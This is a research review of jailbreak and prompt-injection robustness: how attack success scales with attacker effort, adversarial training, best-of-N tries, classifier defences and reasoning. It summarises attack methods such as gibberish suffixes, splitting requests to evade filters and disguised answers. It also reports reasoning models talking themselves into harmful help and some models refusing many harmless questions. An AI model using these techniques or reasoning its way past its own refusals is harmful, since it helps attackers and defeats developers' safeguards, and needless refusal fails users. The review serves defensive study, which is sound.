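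Jailbreak success mostly doesn't depend on the capability gap. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. When its experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, they needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on one, and more than seven hours on the other. The institute credits improvements like this to added layers of defence, such as safety training and real-time monitoring.

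*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result from a newer contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages that 13 AI agents were reading. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's GPQA score and its attack success rate was −0.31, in the direction the capability-gap curve predicts but not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

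With only thirteen models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so there could still be a fairly strong protective effect. The contest also involved prompt injection, while the capability-gap study involved jailbreaks. A model that reads a hostile email has to work out whose instructions to follow, which is a different problem from recognising that a user's request is harmful.

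Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded against Gemini 8.5% of the time and against Kimi 4.8% of the time. Part of that difference arises because Kimi can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which agents operate a computer by looking at the screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in those scenarios, at 16.2%. Even without them, Gemini would have been the easiest of the 13 models to attack, though by a much smaller margin.

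Within a single family, more capable models do seem to be more robust. Attacks succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Models from one developer probably share much of their safety training, so comparing them is a fairer test of capability than comparing models from different companies. However, the sample is only three models, and Anthropic may have put more safety work into the largest one. Success rates also vary less than threefold within the family, compared with seventeenfold across all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that family and training recipe matter more than raw capability.

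When attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 were rerun on the other models in the contest, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each, whereas none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Attacks that break more robust models therefore seem to work often on less robust ones too, but a model's GPQA score isn't a very good guide to how robust it is.

The attackers here were human, so these results don't contradict the finding that better models make better attackers. They do weaken the finding that more capable targets are harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets ranging from old, small models to recent ones, and over that range capability and safety training tend to rise together. Frontier models are all capable, so differences in safety training can show more clearly among them.

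### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the full grid of attackers and targets with this year's models. The closest study is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested open models without refusals against three of Anthropic's closed models. The researchers used one Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When they added Fable 5.1 some months later, that Qwen was no longer the strongest available, so they switched to a newer one. They warn that the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is therefore between pairs of models. Because both the attacker and the target changed, the results can't separate their effects. Measuring how jailbreak success changes with the capability gap would have required running several attackers of different strengths against the same target.

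Other recent evidence concerns only the target's capability, and it doesn't show that more capable targets are consistently harder to attack. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 fits the idea that better models resist attacks better, but GPT-5-Nano's low rate contradicts it. One possible reason is that small models sometimes attempt the hostile instruction but fail to complete it, which would make them look safer than they are.

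*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that produced better work were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack, the opposite of what the curve predicts. A language model rated the quality of the travel plans, financial articles and code that each model produced. An agent that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well. Greater capability might help a target spot a trick in a chat window, but when the target has tools, it also makes the target more useful to anyone who manages to trick it.

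So the curve hasn't clearly held for newer targets, at least not when they work as agents, and its account of attackers hasn't been properly retested. A new grid would need targets that differ in capability but have had the same safety training, and only a developer could easily produce those. It would also need a better way to rate attackers than their MMLU-Pro scores. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to attack other models, and an attacker like that could be far more dangerous than a general model with the same score.

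## Attack effort against defence training

Panfilov and colleagues gave every attacker the same 25 tries and varied the models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) instead varied the effort, and measured how much compute an attacker needs as the defender uses more for training. Their attackers are search programs that add gibberish to a prompt, a kind of attack that the capability-gap study left out.

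### Models, tasks and attacks

The defenders came from two families of open models. Pythia is a set of research models all trained on the same data, and the versions tested had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a newer and more capable family, tested at 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

In six of the seven tasks, the model chooses between two answers. It decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether a password is correct, or which of two words is longer. An attack on these tasks succeeds if the model answered correctly before the attack and answers incorrectly after it. Adding gibberish to an email doesn't change whether it is spam, so these attacks can be scored without a judge. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, consists of harmful questions that a model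 should refuse, and a second model judges the replies.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until the attack succeeds or its budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs the target's weights. It calculates which single-token changes should push the model towards the wrong answer, tests the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. BEAST doesn't need the weights and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

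### What size, attack effort and training each do

Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word length. StrongREJECT was the only task on which larger Qwen2.5 models were steadily more robust. The versions used there had already had safety training, which Howe and colleagues think is the reason.

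More attack computing helped much more consistently. Across models and attacks, success rose smoothly with the computing A that the attacker spent, roughly following

odds of success = c × A^a,

where c and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker could double its odds by spending four times as much. In the range the researchers tested, attackers who spent more generally kept gaining.

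The defender's answer was adversarial training. Howe and colleagues started with a model that could already do the task and repeated this loop:

1. Attack 200 examples from the ordinary training data, using the model in its current state as the target.
2. Add the attacked examples to a growing pool.
3. Draw 1,000 examples to train on. Up to 800 come from the pool, and the rest are ordinary ones. Once the pool holds more than 800, recent attacks and those the model handles worst are more likely to be drawn.
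4. Train the model on these 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.

The attack also gets stronger during training, from 8 to 64 iterations for GCG, because a fixed attack would soon almost never succeed and the model would learn nothing more from it. The smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, which kept their total compute similar.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds took models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so the models didn't become robust by misclassifying legitimate emails. The training also took little compute. In the spam task, an attack on one email initially succeeded half the time using a millionth of the compute needed to build the model. After adversarial training that used only ten times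 as much compute as that single attack, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. But each example takes more computation to process in a larger model, and the total computation was higher.

How well the training carried over depended on the new attack. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, which is weaker. Training against RandomToken gave small models some protection against GCG, cutting its success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and gave large ones less. When the researchers moved the gibberish from the end of the text to nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model reliably resisted it.

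Frontier models show a similar pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked any more. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

### The slope at a fixed success rate

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. For each saved copy of a model, they worked out how much computing GCG needed per example to reach that rate, and plotted it against the computing already spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line of slope s means

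A = k × D^s,

where A is the attack computing needed, D is the defence computing, and k is a constant for each model. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence forces the attacker to double its spending too. Below 1, the attacker can keep up more cheaply.

With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker facing a defender that has doubled its training needs only 1.41 times as much computing to keep its success rate at 2%. The defender has to quadruple its training to double the computing the attacker needs. If the defender doubles its training and the attacker doubles its computing, the attacker's success rate therefore rises above 2%.

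The measured slope was below 1 for every model size, and it was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. By this measure, growing budgets favour the attacker as long as the model stays the same size.

But a defender can also move to a larger model. The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, meaning that an attack took more effort against the same amount of defence training. A defender can therefore have the advantage in the long run even if the slope is below 1 at every size. The invented numbers below illustrate this, with a slope of exactly 0.5 for each model.

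| | Defence computing | Attack computing for 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 10 |
| Small model, twice the training | 200 | 14 |
| Larger model, twice the training | 200 | 28 |

Doubling the small model's training raises attack effort by 41%. Doubling the training and moving to the larger model raises it by 183%, although the larger model's line is no steeper than the small model's. A developer that keeps doing both follows a path with a slope of about 1.5.

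Some of this advantage could come from larger models needing more compute to run. Every step of an attack runs the target model, so attacking a larger one takes more compute even if it's just as easy to fool. But every step of adversarial training takes more compute too, so this effect alone would leave the balance unchanged. The defender gains an advantage only if larger models also take more steps to fool. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models did, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. Adversarial training didn't increase the larger models' advantage over smaller ones. The defender's long-run advantage is therefore a projection from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, the newer family, supports it less clearly.

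The two axes also measure different kinds of effort, because the defender trains once to protect every input, while the attacker has to repeat its effort for each new email. At a 2% success rate, the attacker has to attack about 50 emails to expect one success, so its effort per success is about 50 times the amount plotted. A defender facing many attackers can therefore do well even if the slope is unfavourable. But an attacker that needs only one success anywhere can choose whichever email turns out to be easiest.

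The experiment also used only one kind of defence. Howe and colleagues point out that the slope might change in the defender's favour if defenders found attacks to train on by working on a model's internal representations, which takes less compute.

### When the attacker just keeps trying

An attacker can also spend its computing on repeated tries. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues made random changes to harmful requests and kept sending them until the model answered or the attacker had used all N tries. Success across the whole set of requests roughly followed a power law,

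−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

with a and b fitted to each model. This let the researchers forecast success using a tenth of the tries. If a is 5 and b is 0.3, to take round numbers, one try breaks 0.7% of requests, 100 tries break 28%, and 10,000 break 73%.

That is much slower than it would be if tries were independent and every request had the same chance of breaking. At 0.7% per try, 100 tries would then break about half of the requests, and 10,000 would break practically all of them.

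*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers an explanation. Each request follows the simple formula, but some are far harder than others. Suppose that a third of requests have a 10% chance of success per try, a third 1% and a third 0.1%. Ten tries break about 25% of them, 100 break 58%, and 1,000 break 88%. The easy requests break early, and progress then depends on the hard ones. If difficulty varies smoothly and enough requests have a chance close to zero, the average becomes a power law. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law, which the explanation would predict for a model with few very hard requests.

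The power law doesn't fit perfectly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that attack success on some models, such as GPT-4o, seemed to rise slightly faster than a power law predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that the speed-up others have seen at large N may come from using a limited set of requests. Once only the hardest request in the set is left, the simple formula applies again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) avoids assuming a power law by estimating how the chance of success varies between requests.

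For a defender, the spread in odds across requests matters more than the exact curve. In the example, 100 tries break 58% of requests, but most of the other 42% would fall to an attacker who made 1,000. A developer that tests only 100 tries might therefore mistake them for safe. An attacker who wants one particular answer could also have far better or worse odds than the average, because the odds depend on the request.

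The judge's errors also add up over many tries. If it mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a harmful answer, it will report a 63% success rate after 1,000 tries against a model that never complied. Nguyen and colleagues informally read the replies to their repeated, unaltered requests and put the true success rate at 42%, compared with the judge's 50%. Most of those successes therefore seem to have been real, though the researchers leave open how much repeated sampling inflates the count.

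### Hours and dollars to break a deployed system

Commercial chatbots combine safety training with filters, monitoring and account bans, and people attack them with more than gibberish. One way to measure the strength of these defences is to time how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests.

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort needed to jailbreak a system rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems, partly because a publicly known trick still worked on the first, while the second required a new attack. Protection also varied by type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful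 requests. Davies also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The institute's most recent specific figure is six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, released in July, the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute broke the cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to launch, sometimes within hours.

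The fall from seven hours to six doesn't show that safety declined, because the tests differed. The seven-hour test covered biology, which developers defend most heavily, and the later ones covered hacking. For GPT-5.6, the testers also had extensive inside information that an ordinary customer wouldn't have. In February 2026 the institute (often called AISI) also introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an hour of an expert's time can now include a lot of automated work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes the team getting past one chatbot's refusal by having a program send it thousands of prompts.

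Attack effort is easier to compare with a developer's budget when it is measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

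Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the search cost at least 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. But OpenAI pays for the search once to protect all its users, and $14,000 is only the figure that FAR.AI's attacks failed to beat, so the difference doesn't mean that defence is losing. A state-backed group could easily afford $14,000, though most people looking for forbidden advice wouldn't pay it.

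OpenAI has since reported a large improvement from training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of severe biology prompts written to break OpenAI's earlier models, while the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These prompts make Sol look worse than it is in ordinary use. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra didn't just memorise its training. Four outside firms also failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. However, false refusals on harmless biology questions rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

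### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about a defence that leaves the main model unchanged and adds filters around it. These filters, called constitutional classifiers, are trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

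That version checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A jailbreak that counts as a success in a laboratory test may therefore produce much worse help than the model could otherwise give.

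Anthropic's next filter checked each answer together with its question. Paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for the earlier design, which had 13 in 695,000. The difference could be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 queries. The new filter also needed about 50% more compute.

The researchers then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A filter that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second filter that uses more. The first stage can have many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In an early version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe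 adds almost no compute.

The final system uses a fortieth as much compute as the filter that read questions and answers together. If the original 23.7% is a fair baseline, that is about 1% of the compute needed to run the model. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, some of which were presumably real attempts at misuse.

A slope like Howe and colleagues' can't predict a saving like this, because it measures the effect of adding more of the same training. Anthropic changed the design, so its results belong on a different line of the graph. Its trial also measured refusals among real users, whose requests are more unusual than a test set of emails. But the company didn't publish results for a range of defence budgets, so nobody can calculate a slope for the classifiers or tell whether another doubling of effort would help the attacker or the defender more.

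Testers spent more than 1,700 hours in total on the final system, and none found an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This result may not hold for other attackers. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme also found no such attack on the early two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

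## Adding reasoning to each side

A developer pays for adversarial training before anyone uses the model. Reasoning models can also use extra computing when they answer, by writing out intermediate steps before the reply. This extra computing is called inference-time compute, and many services let the customer choose how much to buy. In the refund dispute, the shop's model could take longer to check a claim, and the customer's model could take longer to plan one.

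### What reasoning does for a defender

Without reasoning, a model has to decide as soon as it has read the message. Reasoning lets it first list the policy's conditions, look up the delivery date, count 47 days, and work out that an instruction on the scanned receipt didn't come from the shop.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists what a model needs to keep to a policy under attack. The model must be able to tell the shop's instructions from the customer's text. A policy must cover the case, and the model must know that policy and be able to apply it to requests unlike those in its training. Extra reasoning mainly helps with applying the policy.

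The researchers tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without training either one on the attacks. In the simplest task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text inside a marked block. The attacker wrote that text to try to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. The rule is unambiguous, and it's easy to check whether the attack worked.

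One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a smaller reasoning model, which had up to 25 attempts and got feedback on its failures. More examples or attempts raised the success rate, but for a given amount of attacking effort, the rate generally fell towards zero as the target reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted hostile instructions in a web page the target was reading to answer a factual question.

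The evidence from the attacking model is a little weaker than the evidence from the fixed examples. The researchers plotted the target's total compute over each series of attempts, and a series ended at the first success. Quick successes therefore appear at the low-compute end of the graph, whatever their cause.

A small amount of reasoning by the target can even help the attacker. When the attacker's goal was to make the target multiply its answer by seven, a target with very little compute couldn't follow the attacker's pattern, so the attack's success rate rose before it fell as compute increased. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) found a similar rise and fall with OpenAI's GPT-5. Its attack succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests at the minimal reasoning setting, 23% at the low setting, and none at medium.

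Reasoning helped much less where the policy was unclear. In another test, Zaremba and colleagues told the attacking model to obtain information relevant to a harmful request. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. An early tactic was to drop the stated bad intent and ask about the subject in general. For example, a question about how people used to get away with plagiarism can produce an answer that a judge scores as harmful but breaks no clear rule. The researchers blame a mismatch between the judge and the target's policy.

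In the shop example, reasoning should help the model catch a false delivery date, because it can compare the 47 days since delivery with the 30-day limit. Reasoning would help less if the policy allowed late refunds "in exceptional circumstances" and the customer told a sad story. Even after an hour of reasoning, the model could still have no basis for deciding whether the circumstances were exceptional.

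People attacking real content policies got results between these extremes. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. Raising reasoning from the lowest level to the highest therefore roughly doubled the attackers' effort, which is useful but far from enough to stop every attack.

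Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and attacks succeed more often, though the prompt mostly failed against o1-preview. Defenders can watch for this, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. Unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the target reasoned longest than in the median case, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops. Fortune (2025) reported on a later attack that exploits the reasoning of commercial models and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests.

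### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but many open models display theirs. Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They gave each model a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer, and if it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

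When the researchers scored only the final answers, more reasoning also helped. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success at protecting a secret key in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But more reasoning made little difference to how models handled harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

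The results reversed when the researchers scored the reasoning itself. The reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B was free of the attacker's planted instruction about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000 tokens.

The formula for repeated tries explains why. Each extra token of visible reasoning works like another try for the attacker, and the defender pays for it. If each token has a probability p of giving her something she wants, her chance over L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is one in 10,000, then 100 tokens give her a 1% chance and 16,000 tokens about 80%.

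The formula assumes that the risk per token stays the same, but a model might stop mentioning a secret once its reasoning concludes that the secret should be protected. Hostile text in the reasoning also doesn't always do harm. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer, so Wu and colleagues treat that result as less worrying in practice. A secret key, however, is compromised as soon as it appears in the reasoning. The shop has similar secrets. If its model's reasoning mentions that claims under $200 don't need photographs, the customer can use that on her next try, even though the model refused her this time.

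Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. In a public contest, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can have consequences even if nobody sees it. Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models that had no built-in tool use. One Phi-4 model avoided an unsafe tool call in 100% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000. If the shop's model can issue a payment halfway through its reasoning, it may do so before it corrects its mistake.

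### Why prior robustness matters

Zaremba and colleagues also found that reasoning did little to protect a model against images that an attacker had subtly altered. At the highest level of reasoning, the altered images still fooled the model 39% of the time, down from 46%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the robustness from inference compute hypothesis, or RICH. It holds that reasoning protects a model more when the attacked input resembles its training data, because more reasoning doesn't help a model apply a rule to an image it can't make out.

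They first tested three small models that handle both images and text. One had no adversarial training, one had a little, and one had a lot. An attacker with access to the weights altered a picture step by step until the model misnamed an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers crudely added inference-time compute by telling the model to trust a written description over the picture and repeating the description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed.

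| Adversarial training | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text multiplied the attacker's work by 2.5 for the heavily trained model, but by only 1.2 for the untrained one. As the hypothesis predicts, the lightly trained model benefited more when the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, closer to ordinary pictures, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

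Repeating a sentence isn't much like reasoning, so a second test had the models reason step by step about 200 images that others had altered in advance. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the untrained model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the two trained models as statistically significant. But the three gains were 13, 19 and 22 images, so the difference between the models is less certain than the significance results suggest.

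Results from two larger models gave clearer support. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters rose from 27.0% to 27.5%, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion rose from 13.0% to 18.0%, so size wasn't a substitute for adversarial training. A model built for long reasoning also gained significantly from thousands of reasoning tokens only after the researchers made its image-processing part more robust.

If this holds for text as well, a developer should get more from adversarial training and reasoning together than from either alone. Howe and colleagues' slopes, measured on models that didn't reason, could then understate the benefit of training. But adversarial training also lowered performance on unaltered images, where the heavily trained model scored 62.0% without reasoning, compared with 69.5% for the untrained one.

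### How reasoning can undo a refusal

Training a model to reason can damage its earlier safety training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open models before and after they were trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Each model received 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. Answers from both were judged harmful using the same low threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5.

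In their reasoning, the models often made up an excuse for the user. For example, when asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model might reason that the user was probably a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then help. Excuses like this appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked whether the requests were safe, the models still correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

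To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach had one model rewrite each sentence containing an excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activity towards compliance, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train this model raised its refusal rate above 95% with no loss of reasoning ability. In about 37% of its safe answers, the model refused even though its reasoning still contained an excuse.

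*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a wider range of damage. Reasoning training raised average scores on a mathematics test from 49.8% to 70.8%. But among models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, the share of adversarial prompts that failed to get a harmful response fell from 80% to 20%. Models trained on written examples of reasoning refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. For a shop, weaker resistance to adversarial prompts would mean more fraudulent refunds, and more refusals of harmless questions would mean more angry customers.

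These comparisons mix the effect of the training with the effect of reasoning before a given response. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, separated the two effects by testing models with a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. Without an attack, the models refused almost every harmful request in either mode. Under an attack that disguises the text of the request, Qwen3-8B refused 92% of the time with reasoning off and 57% with it on. For GLM 4.6, refusals fell from 95% to 71%. An attack based on persuasion produced smaller drops.

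The researchers think that a long chain of reasoning draws the model's attention away from the original input. That may be right, but a simpler explanation for part of the effect is that reasoning may help a model decipher a disguised request it would otherwise have failed to understand. The hump in Zaremba and colleagues' results supports this explanation.

The good and bad results for defenders can both be true. Zaremba and colleagues saw the largest gains when the model was given a clear rule and only had to use its reasoning to apply it. The open models in the later studies had to rely on a trained tendency to refuse, which reasoning can override if the developer hasn't taught the model to reason about safety. An attacker doesn't need the model to refuse, so training that weakens this tendency makes the model a worse defender and may also mean the attacker doesn't have to bypass its refusals.

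### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak other models, then left them to plan and carry out the attacks. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, on 70 harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. According to the study's 2025 preprint, three judge models, two of which were also targets, scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

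The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of models produced a top score at some point. It is not the share of all attacks that worked. Pooling the pairs this way can make weak attacks look strong. If each pair had independently succeeded on 10% of the requests, the pooled rate would have been about 98%.

Results for individual targets are more informative, though each still pools four attackers. The attackers together succeeded on 2.9% of the requests against Claude 4 Sonnet, 32.9% against Llama 3.1 70B, 34.3% against o4-mini, 61.4% against GPT-4o and 90.0% against DeepSeek-V3. Success rates also varied widely by attacker. Against the nine targets together, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90.0% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.4% and Qwen3 235B on 12.9%.

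Qwen3 failed as an attacker. It often told the target its plan, which made the attack easy to spot, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The successful attackers had other limits. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained something harmful and withdrew from the conversation, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

To check whether reasoning made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. Only 4 of the 900 replies it drew from the targets got the top score. This is a fairly good control, because DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model. But R1 also had further training, and the study didn't vary how long any attacker reasoned, so it can't show how much an extra thousand tokens of reasoning would help. Qwen3's failure shows that an attacker can reason at length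 and still do badly.

Many of these models came out within about a year of one another, so the wide spread in results suggests that knowing two models belong to the same generation helps little in predicting whether an attack will succeed. Knowing whether the target reasons isn't enough either. The reasoning model o4-mini was about as resistant as the older Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't reason, and both were much more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does. Differences in safety training are the most likely cause, as they were for the exceptions to the capability-gap curve. Gemini was the only model used as both attacker and target, but its 71.4% as a target combines results from all four attackers, so it isn't the result of Gemini against itself.

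A simple defence also worked well. When the researchers added a reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful, DeepSeek-R1 got only 5 top scores from 900 messages. They didn't measure how many legitimate conversations the reminder would disrupt.

### Counting the cost on both sides

Reasoning attackers are cheap to run. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers averaged 532 tokens per message when they used technical jargon. Ten messages of that length would cost less than three cents at an assumed $5 per million tokens, though hidden reasoning would add to that.

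Suppose the shop adds 4,000 tokens of reasoning to each reply. At the same price, that costs two cents a reply, or $20,000 over a million legitimate requests. Suppose each try also costs the customer two cents, and the shop's extra reasoning raises the number of tries per success from 11.0 to 22.6, as it did for the human testers. Her cost per success rises from 22 cents to 45 cents, which is still tiny compared with a $180 prize. But if a clear rule lets the shop's reasoning cut her chance of success to one in 10,000 per try, a success costs her $200 and the attack no longer pays.

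The shop can lower its bill by having its model reason at length only when it is about to pay. If one conversation in fifty reaches that point, the cost falls from $20,000 to $400. Some of that spending also improves answers for honest customers, so it isn't purely a security expense.

The customer has to pay for her model's reasoning as well. If using ten times as much computing per try raises her chance of success from 1% to 5%, each success costs her twice as much as before. The extra reasoning is still worth buying if the shop closes her account after a few refusals, because her tries are then more limited than her money. Limiting tries therefore makes reasoning more valuable to attackers, even though it makes attacks harder overall.

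Researchers haven't agreed on a unit for these comparisons. *Jailbreak-Zero* counts tokens, and treats each token a model writes as equal to three that it reads. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed half the time. *Red-TTT* (2026) counts the messages that the attacking model generates. Its attacker updates some of its own weights during the attack, and beats an unchanging attacker that generates the same number of messages. That count leaves out the computation needed for the updates, which is reportedly small.

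### One model on both sides

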